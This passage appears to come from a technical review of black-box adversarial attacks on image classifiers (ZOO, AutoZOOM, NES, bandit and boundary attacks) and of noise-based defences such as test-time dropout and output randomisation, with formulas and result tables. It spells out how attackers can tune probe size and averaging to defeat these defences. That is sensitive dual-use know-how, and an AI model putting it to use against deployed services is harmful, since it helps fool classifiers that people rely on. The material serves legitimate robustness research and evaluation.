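| Attack | MNIST success (mean queries) | CIFAR-10 success (mean queries) | ImageNet success (mean queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, bilinear | 99.4% (13,325) | 97.0% (10,015) | 76% (2,226,405) |
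| AutoZOOM, bilinear | 99.9% (612) | 99.3% (624) | 100% (14,229) |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% (510) | 100% (259) | 100% (13,525) |

The query counts cover only the queries made up to the first adversarial image. On ImageNet, AutoZOOM's distortion per pixel at that point was about three times ZOO's. The autoencoder cut queries by more than half on CIFAR-10 but by only 5% on ImageNet. Tu and colleagues recommend the bilinear version for testing models because it needs no training.

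The update size probably explains much of the 150-fold saving on ImageNet, which Tu and colleagues credit to the random-direction estimator. Both attacks use the smaller space, so it cannot explain the saving. Both started with an update size of 0.002, but ZOO updates only 128 values for every 256 queries. In 14,229 queries it would update each of the 3,072 values about twice and move it by less than 0.005 in total, while AutoZOOM would update every value about 7,000 times. ZOO might have needed far fewer queries with a larger update size, but the experiment did not test this.

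A separate test compared AutoZOOM with and without the autoencoder. Searching the smaller space saved 35% to 40% of the queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at least 95% on ImageNet, where the full-space attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries. Because a 16-fold reduction in dimensions saved well under half of the queries on CIFAR-10, the smaller space must have missed much of the useful gradient.

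AutoZOOM's probes would be too short to work on a service that accepts only 8-bit images. The length of the whole probe, h, is 1 divided by the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, a probe changes each value by about 0.000006, less than a six-hundredth of an 8-bit level.

### Reusing gradients and neighbouring pixels

Ilyas and colleagues asked whether any estimator could recover the gradient more accurately from the same random measurements. Each measured slope gives a linear equation in the p unknown entries of the gradient. With fewer equations than unknowns, the standard least-squares solution is the shortest vector that satisfies all the equations. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this is the best estimate for an attacker who knows nothing else about the gradient, and that the NES estimate is almost the same.

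Their theorem does little to support the second claim at realistic sizes. It bounds the difference between how far the two estimates extend along the true gradient. For 100 queries and 300,000 input values, the bound is 1.25 times ‖g‖², but the difference can never exceed ‖g‖² anyway. The claim is still right. With q directions and p input values, the least-squares estimate has a cosine of about √(q/p) with the true gradient, and the NES estimate has one of about √(q/(p + q + 1)). For 100 directions on Inception-v3, the two cosines agree to within 0.1%.

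To use fewer queries, the attacker needs prior information about the gradient, and Ilyas and colleagues found two sources of it. The first is the gradient at the previous step. In an NES attack on ImageNet images, gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so an attack that estimates each gradient from scratch discards most of the information it has already gathered. The second is the structure of the image, since the gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels. Averaging the gradient over square tiles left its direction fairly close to the original, even when the tiles were large.

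Their attack uses both. It treats the problem as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the payoff of that action. Here the action is a guess v at the gradient's direction, which the attack keeps from one step to the next. Each step works as follows:

1. The attack draws a random direction u and forms two new guesses by adding a multiple of u to v and subtracting it.
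2. It moves the image a short way along each new guess and queries the model at both places.
3. It shifts v towards the guess that raised the loss more, by an amount proportional to the difference.
4. It moves the image one step along v, or along the signs of v if the limit is on L-infinity distortion.

Read literally, the published pseudocode shifts v in the wrong direction in step 3, because it adds a term that it should subtract.

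Each step uses two queries, whereas the NES attack in the same experiments used 100 per step under an L-infinity limit and 10 under an L2 limit. The attack uses the similarity between neighbouring pixels by storing in v only one value per colour channel for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels. For Inception-v3, this reduces the size of v from 268,203 values to about 7,500.

The comparison used untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with Inception-v3 as the model and a limit of 10,000 queries. The last column counts only the images on which NES succeeded.

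| Limit on | Attack | Success | Mean queries, successes | Mean queries, NES successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| L-infinity | Bandit, past gradients only | 88.4% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| L-infinity | Bandit, past gradients and tiles | 95.4% | 1,117 | 703 |
| L2 | NES | 65.6% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| L2 | Bandit, past gradients only | 69.6% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| L2 | Bandit, past gradients and tiles | 84.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

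Under the L-infinity limit, reusing past gradients lets the bandit attack use 30% fewer queries than NES on the images where NES succeeds. Its mean over all its successful attacks is slightly higher, at 1,781 queries compared with 1,735 for NES, because it also succeeds on harder images where NES fails. Under the L2 limit, most of the improvement comes from the tiles.

The paper describes the full attack as six and three times less likely to fail than NES, but the failure rates in its table differ by factors of only 4.8 and 2.2. The advantage also depends on the network. With settings tuned on Inception-v3, the full attack failed on 17.2% of images against a VGG network under the L2 limit, compared with 11.6% for NES.

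Square tiles are a crude model of how slopes vary, since they force pixels within a tile to share a slope and treat pixels on either side of an edge as unrelated. In *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020) use a smoother model, treating the gradient as a random draw from a normal distribution in which neighbouring entries are correlated. In the simplest version, the distribution has two parameters, one for a pixel's own term and one for its link to adjacent pixels. The attacker fits both to rough gradient estimates from a few images.

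For each new image, the attack combines this distribution with the measured changes in loss to compute the most plausible gradient, then takes a single signed step. A measurement at one place also informs the estimates nearby. The covariance matrix for a 224 by 224 colour photograph would have 150,528 rows and columns, too many to handle directly. But the covariances follow the same pattern across the image, so a fast Fourier transform can do the calculation. Sahu and colleagues report that this one-step attack beats the bandit attack, especially with small query budgets.

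### Estimating the gradient at the decision boundary

The attacks from 2018 estimate the gradient at the current image, wherever it lies. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead makes most of its estimates on the decision boundary. Label-only attacks had used the boundary for years, because a small probe can change the label only there. *GSBA^K* also uses the information in the scores.

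For an untargeted attack, they define the margin F as the probability of the best wrong class minus that of the true class. F is negative at the original image, zero on the boundary and positive beyond it. The attack then proceeds in four stages:

1. Starting from the original image, it estimates the gradient of F from 30 random probes and moves an L2 distance of 6 along it, repeating this until the label changes.
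2. It searches back towards the original image by repeated halving until it finds a point on the boundary.
3. It estimates the gradient at that point by adding up F(x + z) · z over a set of random probes z.
4. It looks for a new boundary point nearer to the original image, in the plane that contains the original, the current boundary point and the estimated gradient.

It then repeats stages 3 and 4 until the query budget runs out. The number of probes grows with the square root of the round number, so the fourth round uses 60.

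Stage 3 needs no query at x. Since F(x) is zero on the boundary, F(x + z) equals the difference F(x + z) − F(x), and each probe gives a one-sided slope with a single query. Working at the boundary also avoids the problem that led Chen and colleagues to use logarithms. The two leading classes are tied there, so neither can have a probability near 1, and raw probabilities are sensitive to small changes in the input. The probes contain only low-frequency patterns, which is another way to restrict the search to smooth changes.

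Stage 4 follows a semicircle whose diameter joins the original image to the current boundary point. If the boundary were a straight line in the semicircle's plane, its nearest point to the original image would lie on this circle. This is because the shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, and any right angle whose sides pass through the two ends of the diameter has its corner on the circle. A better gradient estimate brings the nearest boundary point in this plane closer to the nearest point on the whole boundary.

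Reza and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 network on 1,000 ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. The table shows how the success rate grows with the query budget.

| Query budget | Untargeted, L2 limit 2 | Targeted, L2 limit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.4% | – |
| 5,000 | 85.3% | 36.3% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 71.6% |
| 20,000 | 98.7% | 92.2% |
| 30,000 | 99.3% | 97.3% |

With 10,000 queries, Square attack, a random search that Reza and colleagues regard as the previous best, had a success rate of 85.6% in untargeted attacks and 35.5% in targeted ones. With 1,000 queries, it matched the attack that estimates gradients at the boundary in the untargeted setting, so estimating those gradients gives an advantage only when the attacker has enough queries for several rounds.

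The 2018 evolution strategies attack needed a similar number of queries for targeted attacks, but it could change every input value by up to 0.05. In an image of this size, changes that large would allow an L2 distortion of 19.4, nearly five times the limit of 4 here. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but much of the progress since 2018 seems to be in making smaller changes with a similar number of queries.

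The K in the attack's name refers to a harder goal, replacing all of the top K labels. In a targeted attack, K chosen classes must fill the top K places. A probe may raise the probability of one chosen class and lower another's, so the estimator gives more weight to probes that move many of the chosen classes the right way. In a test on 100 images with K = 5, this weighting reached the boundary after a median of 5,710 queries, compared with 7,368 for an estimator that tracked only the least likely of the chosen classes. The goal still requires many queries. With K = 4, an L2 limit of 4 and 40,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 63.4% of images, compared with 98.6% for a single target class.

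## Dropout and other noise inside the model

Every estimate described so far relies on the model returning the same scores for the same image. If the scores vary at random, the attacker can't separate that variation from the effect of the probe, and dividing by a small probe size magnifies it. Brendel and colleagues regard this as an easy defence and write that adding random elements such as dropout will "severely impede the numerical gradient estimate", but they report no experiment to support the claim. How much the noise affects the estimate depends partly on the attacker, who chooses the probe size and can repeat queries.

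### How dropout makes scores vary

Dropout is a training technique that stops a network from relying too heavily on particular combinations of units. For each training example, the network switches off each unit in a chosen layer independently with probability r. It multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − r) so that the layer's average output stays the same. The pattern of switched-off units is called the mask. A layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ possible masks, each defining a slightly different sub-network.

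Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, explain why dropout is normally off when a trained model makes predictions. Ideally, the model would average the predictions of all its sub-networks, but there are far too many to run. Running the full network once, with every unit on, approximates that average well.

A model that uses dropout only in training is deterministic when queried, so it is no harder to probe than any other. Brendel and colleagues' claim applies only if dropout stays on at test time, with a new mask for every query. If the mask were drawn once and kept, the model would be another fixed network, and the attacker could estimate its gradients as usual. A service could compute the mask from the image, so that repeating a query always gave the same answer, but neighbouring images would still get different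 masks, and the attacker could average over those images.

The noise depends on the dropout rate and on how much each unit contributes. If a unit adds c to a logit when every unit is on, dropout gives that contribution a variance of c²r/(1 − r), where r is the dropout rate. If 256 units each add or subtract 0.1, the logit has a standard deviation of 1.6√(r/(1 − r)), which is 0.16 at a dropout rate of 1% and 1.6 at 50%.

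### The noise in a finite difference

Let each reading of the loss contain independent noise with standard deviation s. Variances add, so the difference between two readings has noise of s√2. Dividing by 2h gives the noise in the symmetric difference:

s√2 / (2h) = s / (h√2).

With s = 0.01 and ZOO's probe size of 0.0001, the noise in each slope estimate is about 71. Averaging N pairs of queries divides the noise by √N, so reducing it to 1 takes about 5,000 pairs for one pixel. Even then the noise would far exceed the slopes, which averaged only about 0.0019 in the earlier Inception-sized example. A probe of 0.05 cuts the noise to 0.14 before any averaging, but reducing it to 0.0019 would still take about 5,500 pairs per pixel.

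Random directions cope much better. The slope along a random direction is typically as large as the length of the whole gradient, ‖g‖, which is about √p times a typical pixel's slope. The noise in the two readings stays the same. Adding it to the cosine formula for random directions shows that the attacker needs more directions by a factor of about

1 + s² / (2h²‖g‖²),

provided the number of directions is far below the number of input values. The table gives both quantities for s = 0.01 and a gradient of length 1.

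| Probe size h | Noise in one pixel's slope | Increase in random directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 71 | 5,001 times |
| 0.001 | 7.1 | 51 times |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.5 times |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.02 times |

The same noise can therefore stop an attack with very short probes and barely slow down one with longer probes. A steeper gradient also helps the attacker, since doubling the gradient's length cuts the number of extra queries to a quarter. For noise added directly to the scores, Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, also find that the signal-to-noise ratio can grow with the square of h/s.

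### The best probe size under noise

A longer probe reduces the noise but increases the truncation error. For one pixel, the mean squared error of the symmetric difference is

s²/(2h²) + (f‴h²/6)².

Setting its derivative with respect to h to zero gives −s²/h³ + (f‴)²h³/9 = 0, so the best probe size is

h = (3s / |f‴|)^(1/3).

The formula for rounding error also applies here, with s in place of ε. For s = 0.01 and f‴ = 1, it gives h = 0.31 and a typical error of 0.028. An attacker can estimate s by sending the same image a few dozen times and measuring how much the loss varies.

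Unlike rounding error, random noise can be reduced by averaging repeated queries. Averaging M readings at each point reduces the noise from s to s/√M, which makes the best probe a little shorter. The total error falls only with the cube root of M, so halving it takes eight times as many queries.

A probe of 0.31 covers almost a third of a pixel's range, so a symmetric difference is impossible for pixels close to black or white. A long probe is also more likely to cross kinks in the network's output. With random directions, every pixel moves at once, so curvature becomes a problem at much smaller values of h. Hayes's symmetric attack on a noise-free model worked best at h = 0.01. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found that lengthening the probe from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet raised the failure rate of the evolution strategies attack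 (NES) from 5.1% to 22.8%, and that of the bandit attack from 5.0% to 25.7%. The longest useful probe for these attacks therefore seems to be around 0.01.

### Tests of dropout and similar noise

Wang and colleagues tested a defence they call defensive dropout, which applies dropout at test time. They applied it to one fully connected layer, which has 200 units in the MNIST network and 256 in the CIFAR-10 network. Their procedure raises the dropout rate until the loss of accuracy reaches a chosen limit.

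On MNIST, a test-time dropout rate of 50% cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 100% to 13.89% and lowered accuracy by 0.8%. On CIFAR-10, a dropout rate of 70% cut the attack's success rate to 43.33%, with accuracy on unaltered images at 77%, about three points below the network's best. Dropout also cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 90.67% to 26.78%.

These were all white-box attacks, in which the attacker knew the weights and dropout rates and computed exact gradients on randomly sampled sub-networks. Each gradient came from a single mask, so the attacker never had to compare scores from two different masks and divide their difference by a small h. A score-based attacker has to do this, and should do worse if the attack is otherwise the same. But Wang and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over several masks at each step, which is the obvious response to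 this defence.

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) contrasts defensive dropout, which ignores the size of a unit's output, with stochastic activation pruning, in which the chance of dropping a unit depends on that size. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, pruning reduced the success of Carlini and Wagner's attack only to 77.78%, a smaller reduction than dropout achieved with similar accuracy. They attribute the difference to the larger variance that dropout gives the gradients.

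*An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (2020) also tested dropout, but only against the fast gradient sign method. Dropout raised accuracy under that attack from 23% to 79% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 98% to 96%. No one seems to have published a test of dropout itself against ZOO or NES.

*Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) adds normally distributed noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers. The network learns the amount of noise during training, which includes adversarial examples. In an untargeted test on 200 CIFAR-10 images, ZOO succeeded on close to 80% when the network had adversarial training but no noise. Its success rate was 69.61% with noise on the layer outputs, 57.72% with noise on the weights, and 50.00% with both.

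Noise on the layer outputs, the version most like dropout, had the smallest effect. All three success rates are surprisingly high for an attack whose standard probe is 0.0001. The test may have used a longer probe, or some successes may be chance errors. A randomised model can mislabel an image on one query and label it correctly on the next, so an attack that stops at the first wrong label may count a chance error as a success. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by counting an image as adversarial only if the model's average scores rank a wrong class highest.

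Averaging gradients can remove the apparent benefit of parametric noise injection. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this with a white-box attack in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten gradient steps under an L-infinity limit of 2/255. The network without noise kept 65.44% accuracy, and the one with noise added to its weights kept 70.26%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.70%, below that of the network without noise.

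Papers call this averaging attack expectation over transformation (EOT). Popovic and colleagues credit Athalye and colleagues with showing that it defeats many randomised defences. Averaging requires only more computation from a white-box attacker, but a score-based attacker has to make more queries, and the noise in each gradient estimate also depends on the probe size.

### Random Noise Defense

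Qin and colleagues studied this trade-off in detail with noise added to the input. Their Random Noise Defense adds a fresh normally distributed random number, with standard deviation ν, to every input value each time a query arrives. In a locally linear model, this makes the score vary with standard deviation ν‖g‖. The gradient's length then cancels out of the formula for the extra directions, which becomes

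1 + ν² / (2h²).

The increase now depends only on the noise-to-probe ratio, ν/h. The attacker needs 1.5 times as many directions when noise and probe are equal, and 201 times as many when the ratio is 20. With a one-sided difference, the attacker needs 1 + 2ν²/h² times as many, which is 801 times at a ratio of 20.

Qin and colleagues prove three theorems about the defence. The first covers an attack that follows one-sided estimates along random directions. It gives an upper bound on the number of queries the attack needs to reach a point where the slope is nearly zero, and the bound grows with (ν/h + √2/2)². A ν/h ratio of 20 multiplies the bound by about 858 compared with no noise, close to the factor of 801 in the linear calculation.

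Their second theorem allows the attacker to average M repeated readings. Averaging shrinks part of the error bound, but a term proportional to ν⁴/h² remains however large M becomes. That term comes from the proof and does not limit the attack. With unlimited repeats, the attacker would know the average score at each point exactly, and the difference between two exact averages contains no noise. The bound does not support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that averaging can help only to a limited extent, because an upper bound can be larger than the true error.

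The final theorem, on random searches, bounds the probability that noise reverses a decision to keep or reject a change. The bound rises with ν and falls as the true change in score grows. It is again an upper bound, so it limits how often noise can cause wrong decisions but does not guarantee any protection.

The experimental results match what the noise-to-probe ratio predicts. The experiments used untargeted attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and, unless stated otherwise, at most 10,000 queries. Against a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when the noise and the probe were both 0.01. It failed more often when the probe was shorter or the noise was larger. Qin and colleagues therefore say that earlier work overestimated how well small noise defends a model, because it did not consider longer probes. One of the papers they criticise is *On the Effectiveness of Small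 Input Noise* (2021), which reports that small input noise can neutralise most query-based attacks.

### When averaging helps

With noise of 0.02, 20 times the probe of 0.001, NES failed on 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Qin and colleagues then let the attacker repeat each query ten times and raised the query budget from 10,000 to 100,000. The failure rate fell to 34.2%, but successful attacks used an average of 5,763 queries, up from 1,448. On ImageNet, the failure rate fell from 76.2% to 69.1%, and successful attacks used three times as many queries on average.

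The next table gives failure rates with the budget kept at 10,000 queries, so repeating queries leaves fewer steps for the attack. ZO-signSGD is a gradient-estimation attack similar to NES. SignHunter searches for the right sign at each pixel by flipping signs and watching the loss. Square attack, the random search described earlier, uses a probe size of 0.1 here.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no repeats | CIFAR-10, ten readings | ImageNet, no repeats | ImageNet, ten readings |
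|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD | 49.3% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| Square | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |

On ImageNet, averaging made NES and ZO-signSGD slightly worse but helped the other three attacks. The difference has a simple explanation. An attack that already averages over many random directions can spend its extra queries on repeating old directions or on trying new ones. New directions average out the noise just as well, and they also provide fresh information about the gradient. In the linear model, the queries needed for a given accuracy are proportional to

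M + ν² / (2h²),

which is smallest when M = 1. At a ratio of 20, the total is 201 without repeats and 210 with ten readings, so averaging barely changes the accuracy per query. It does cut the number of steps to a tenth, which probably explains the slightly higher failure rates on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attacks may have had enough steps left for more reliable ones to pay off.

SignHunter and Square attack compare two losses to decide whether to keep a change. A wrong comparison can make them discard a good change or keep a bad one, so they benefit from measuring the same change more precisely. The bandit attack is in between because it estimates a gradient but updates its guess after only two queries.

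Nguyen and colleagues' experiments show the same contrast more clearly. They attacked VGG19 networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. The defences added noise either to the input or to hidden features (the values passed between layers). Clean accuracy was about 95% with these defences. The table shows accuracy after attacks with 10,000 queries, where lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

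| Attack | Input noise, no repeats | Input noise, ten readings | Feature noise, no repeats | Feature noise, ten readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 58.0% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 86.0% |
| SignHunter | 21.8% | 7.6% | 42.4% | 17.0% |
| Square | 27.1% | 3.2% | 58.4% | 23.1% |

Averaging made NES much less effective and the two search attacks much more effective. Any test of a noisy model should therefore try averaging, but for an attack like NES the probe size matters more. Nguyen and colleagues' NES was also weak against the same network without a defence, leaving it with 16.6% accuracy.

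### Noise in hidden features

Nguyen and colleagues' defence adds fresh Gaussian noise to the outputs of selected layers at every query and needs no retraining. It is closer to test-time dropout than Random Noise Defense is, because the defence and dropout both disturb the features inside the network.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that noise makes an attacker misjudge a random change to the image. If the network is locally linear, the true change in score is normally distributed across random directions, and so is the noise. The probability that the noise reverses the sign is then

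(1/π) · arctan(√2 · ν‖g_h‖ / (h‖g‖)),

where ν is now the standard deviation of the feature noise and ‖g_h‖ is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the features. For input noise, the two gradients are the same. Equal noise and probe then reverse about 30% of comparisons, and a ratio of 20 reverses about 49%, close to the 50% of pure guessing.

This analysis applies approximately to dropout, which randomly changes the features by switching some units off and rescaling the rest. The effect on the score depends on the slope of the loss with respect to each feature. Unlike Gaussian noise of a fixed size, dropout changes large outputs more than small ones.

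Placing the noise deeper in a network may give the defender more protection for the same loss of accuracy. The noise reduces accuracy mostly on images whose correct class has a lead that is small relative to the slope. Nguyen and colleagues measured both quantities in a VGG19 network and found a better trade-off in the deeper layers. They also found that the ratio ‖g_h‖/‖g‖ grew when they moved images one gradient step towards an error, so the same noise would mislead the attacker more as the attack progressed.

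Results against gradient estimation are less encouraging. The next table compares the two types of noise on ImageNet at an accuracy loss of about two percentage points. It gives the accuracy left after an NES attack with 10,000 queries. DeiT and ViT are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | No defence | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 41.5% | 40.6% |
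| VGG19 | 0.0% | 11.5% | 28.4% |
| DeiT | 0.8% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| ViT | 7.3% | 59.2% | 58.1% |

Feature noise was clearly better only on VGG19 and slightly worse on the other three models. Its advantage was more consistent against Square attack. Both kinds of noise stopped many attacks from succeeding within 10,000 queries, but the attacker's probe was not tuned in this comparison.

Nguyen and colleagues varied the probe size on CIFAR-10. For VGG19 with feature noise, accuracy under NES was 93.9% at a probe size of 0.001, 92.2% at 0.01, 90.0% at 0.1 and 93.0% at 0.2. A larger probe helped the attack up to a point, as the error formula predicts. The differences are small, probably because the attacks had only 1,000 queries, too few for NES to do much damage even without a defence.

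In 2026, Javeri and colleagues also gave the attacker a small budget, 1,000 queries, when they tested input noise of 0.01. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the noise cut the bandit attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.03% to 41.47% and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On ImageNet, it cut the success rate against a ResNet-50 from 87.05% to 45.56% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. They argue that an attacker can undo random defences with averaging or more queries, but they do not test either against input noise.

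Adding noise to the input did not protect against BruSLeAttack, the sparse attack by Vo and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 79.78% without noise and 82.9% with it. BruSLeAttack and LocSearchAdv both test changes to whole pixels, and these changes are far larger than the noise. Brendel and colleagues applied their claim about dropout to LocSearchAdv, a black-box variant of JSMA, as well as to ZOO, but modest noise should disturb LocSearchAdv's ranking of pixels much less than ZOO's slope estimates.

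### Accuracy lost and queries added

A defender can always stop the attack by adding enough noise, but this also makes the model useless to everyone else. The fairest comparison comes from Qin and colleagues' second set of experiments, where they tuned the probe size and number of repeats for each attack. The last three columns show the share of images on which the attack failed within 10,000 queries.

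| Images and defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.60% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, input noise 0.02 | 93.60% | 5.0% | 47.8% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, input noise 0.05 with fine-tuning | 92.40% | 51.6% | 84.1% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10, noise on the input and every layer | 84.12% | 39.6% | 37.2% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet, none | 74.90% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
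| ImageNet, input noise 0.02 | 73.00% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet, input noise 0.05 with fine-tuning | 71.15% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |

With input noise of 0.02, the tuned NES attack failed on only 5% of CIFAR-10 images, although the defence lowered accuracy by three percentage points. The earlier experiment, which had a 48.4% failure rate, used a probe size of 0.001. The networks may differ, but the choice of probe size probably explains most of the gap in failure rates.

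Fine-tuning, which trains the network further on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise, gives a much better trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points but raised the NES failure rate to 51.6%. Adding noise to the input and every layer lowered accuracy by over 12 points and gave less protection than the fine-tuned network did. NES failed more often, 72.5% of the time, against networks with parametric noise injection, but those networks were also adversarially trained. Against another adversarially trained network, without noise, the failure rate was 80.7%.

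The noise-to-probe ratio roughly predicts the added queries. With noise of 0.02 and a probe of 0.01, the attacker should need three times as many directions. On ImageNet, successful NES attacks averaged 3,042 queries against the noisy model and 1,032 against the undefended one, a factor of 2.9. The average leaves out the 24.5% of images on which the attack ran out of queries, so the true increase is larger. With noise of 0.05, the predicted factor is 13.5.

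Nobody seems to have measured how much test-time dropout adds to the number of queries, but it can be roughly estimated. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed Inception-v3's prediction with an average L2 distortion of 0.373. If the correct class starts with a lead of 7 in the logits, the average slope along that path is about 19. With that slope, a probe of 0.01, and the earlier example of 256 units that each contribute 0.1, a dropout rate of 1% would increase the number of random directions by about a third, and a rate of 50% would increase it about 36 times.

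The 2018 evolution strategies attack used a median of 11,550 queries for a targeted attack on Inception-v3. Dropout that multiplied this by 36 would raise it to about 416,000, which is too many for an attacker limited to 10,000 queries but within the million allowed in the original experiment. With ZOO's probe size of 0.0001, the same dropout would multiply the number of directions needed by about 350,000, so an attacker who kept that setting would fail.

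## Defences that change the returned scores

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and alter the scores before returning them. Small alterations can disrupt a gradient estimate, which depends on tiny differences between the scores for nearly identical images, and still preserve the label, which depends only on which score is largest. In the cat photograph, "cat" leads "dog" by 0.446, but moving one pixel by one 8-bit level in each direction changes the cat probability by 0.0014. A random error of 0.01 is about seven times the difference the attacker wants to measure but only about 1/45 of the lead, so it almost never changes the label.

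### Withholding and rounding scores

The simplest defence is to return fewer scores. Returning only the top class and its probability isn't enough, since the partial-information version of the natural evolution strategies (NES) attack succeeded on 93.6% of images under that restriction. Hiding every score stops score-based attacks, but customers lose the confidence values and label-only attacks still work.

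Rounding keeps the scores readable and hides most small differences, though a longer probe can recover them. When Aithal and Li rounded scores to 8, 4 and 2 bits, ZOO still succeeded on every MNIST image, and AutoZOOM's success rate stayed at exactly 94.5%. They argue that the rounding errors in the two scores the attacker compares are nearly equal and cancel. This fails when both scores round to the same value, because the errors then differ by exactly the amount the attacker was trying to measure. Two bits allow only four levels, so nearly all of ZOO's probes should have returned no difference, which makes the result too odd to show that rounding is useless.

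### Adding noise to the probabilities

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, add fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to every probability each time the model answers. If the top two probabilities differ by δ, the noise swaps them with probability

K = Φ(−δ / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The √2 appears because both probabilities are noisy. A provider who accepts a flip rate of K can therefore use

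s = δ / (√2 · |Φ⁻¹(K)|).

For the cat photograph and a flip rate of 1%, this gives s = 0.136. The published formula mistakenly divides by a variance instead of a standard deviation. It would give s = 0.31, which flips the label about 15% of the time. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because Khan and colleagues chose those noise levels directly. At s = 0.001, a variance of 10⁻⁶, the flip rate reaches 1% only when the top two probabilities are within 0.0033 of each other.

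Noise this small can still ruin ZOO's loss, which uses log-probabilities. For a small error e,

log(p + e) ≈ log p + e/p,

so the logarithm divides the error by the probability. With s = 0.001, the error is about 0.0014 in the logarithm for "cat" and 0.0039 for "dog". In ZOO's attack on the bagel photograph, "grand piano" started with a probability of 0.000006. The same noise is over 160 times that probability, and about half of the noisy values would be negative and have no logarithm at all. The logarithm, which ZOO needs on well-trained networks, therefore also makes it very sensitive to noise.

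Khan and colleagues also point out that averaging noisy logarithms leaves a bias of about −s²/(2p²), however many readings the attacker takes. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm divides this bias by the number of readings.

### How much noise the attacks survive

In Khan and colleagues' tests, noise with a variance of 10⁻⁶ was enough to stop both targeted and untargeted ZOO attacks. Even at a variance of 10⁻⁴, the defended models were as accurate as the undefended ones. The researchers then adapted the attack by averaging 10, 50 or 100 outputs and doubling the number of iterations. Neither change restored its success rate.

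Averaging restored Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which computes exact derivatives of the probabilities. The added noise has zero derivative with respect to the input, so it only changes the weight of each derivative in the loss gradient.

Khan and colleagues report no test with a longer probe, though the noise formula for finite differences suggests that one could change the result. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has the cat photograph's probabilities and lies 0.18 from the decision boundary, the average distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack on that dataset. Its typical slope is then about 0.1 per input value. With s = 0.001 and 100 readings, ZOO's probe of 0.0001 produces noise of 2.9 in each slope estimate, 29 times the slope. A probe of 0.01 would cut the noise to 0.029. The attacker would do much worse on an image whose runner-up class has a probability of 0.0001, because the average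 of 100 readings would still have an error as large as that probability.

The evolution strategies attack, which uses a longer probe and random directions, was harder to stop. On 100 ImageNet images, its success rate fell from 100% to 73% at a noise variance of 10⁻⁴ and to 2% at 10⁻². Aithal and Li ran similar tests with targeted attacks. The table gives the noise as a standard deviation.

| Noise s | ZOO, MNIST | ZOO, CIFAR-10 | ZOO, ImageNet | NES, ImageNet (Aithal and Li) | NES, ImageNet (Khan and colleagues) |
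|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.0% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 77.8% | 20.7% | 0% | 80% | – |
| 0.0001 | 28.7% | 11.7% | 0% | 20% | – |
| 0.001 | 10.7% | 13.6% | 0% | 12% | – |
| 0.01 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 0% | 2% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 10.3% | 8.6% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Noise of one part in a million stopped ZOO completely on ImageNet, but this reflects the short length of ZOO's probe more than the strength of the defence. The two NES columns disagree sharply at s = 0.01, possibly because the attacks had different goals. A targeted attack depends on a probability that starts close to zero, and Khan and colleagues do not state whether their attack was targeted.

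Aithal and Li's ImageNet calculation greatly overstates the number of extra queries because it assumes a probe of 0.00001, a hundredth of the 0.001 that NES normally uses. They argue that a longer probe would not help because it makes the gradient estimate less accurate. That is true of very long probes, but Hayes got the best results with a probe of 0.01, ten times NES's standard length.

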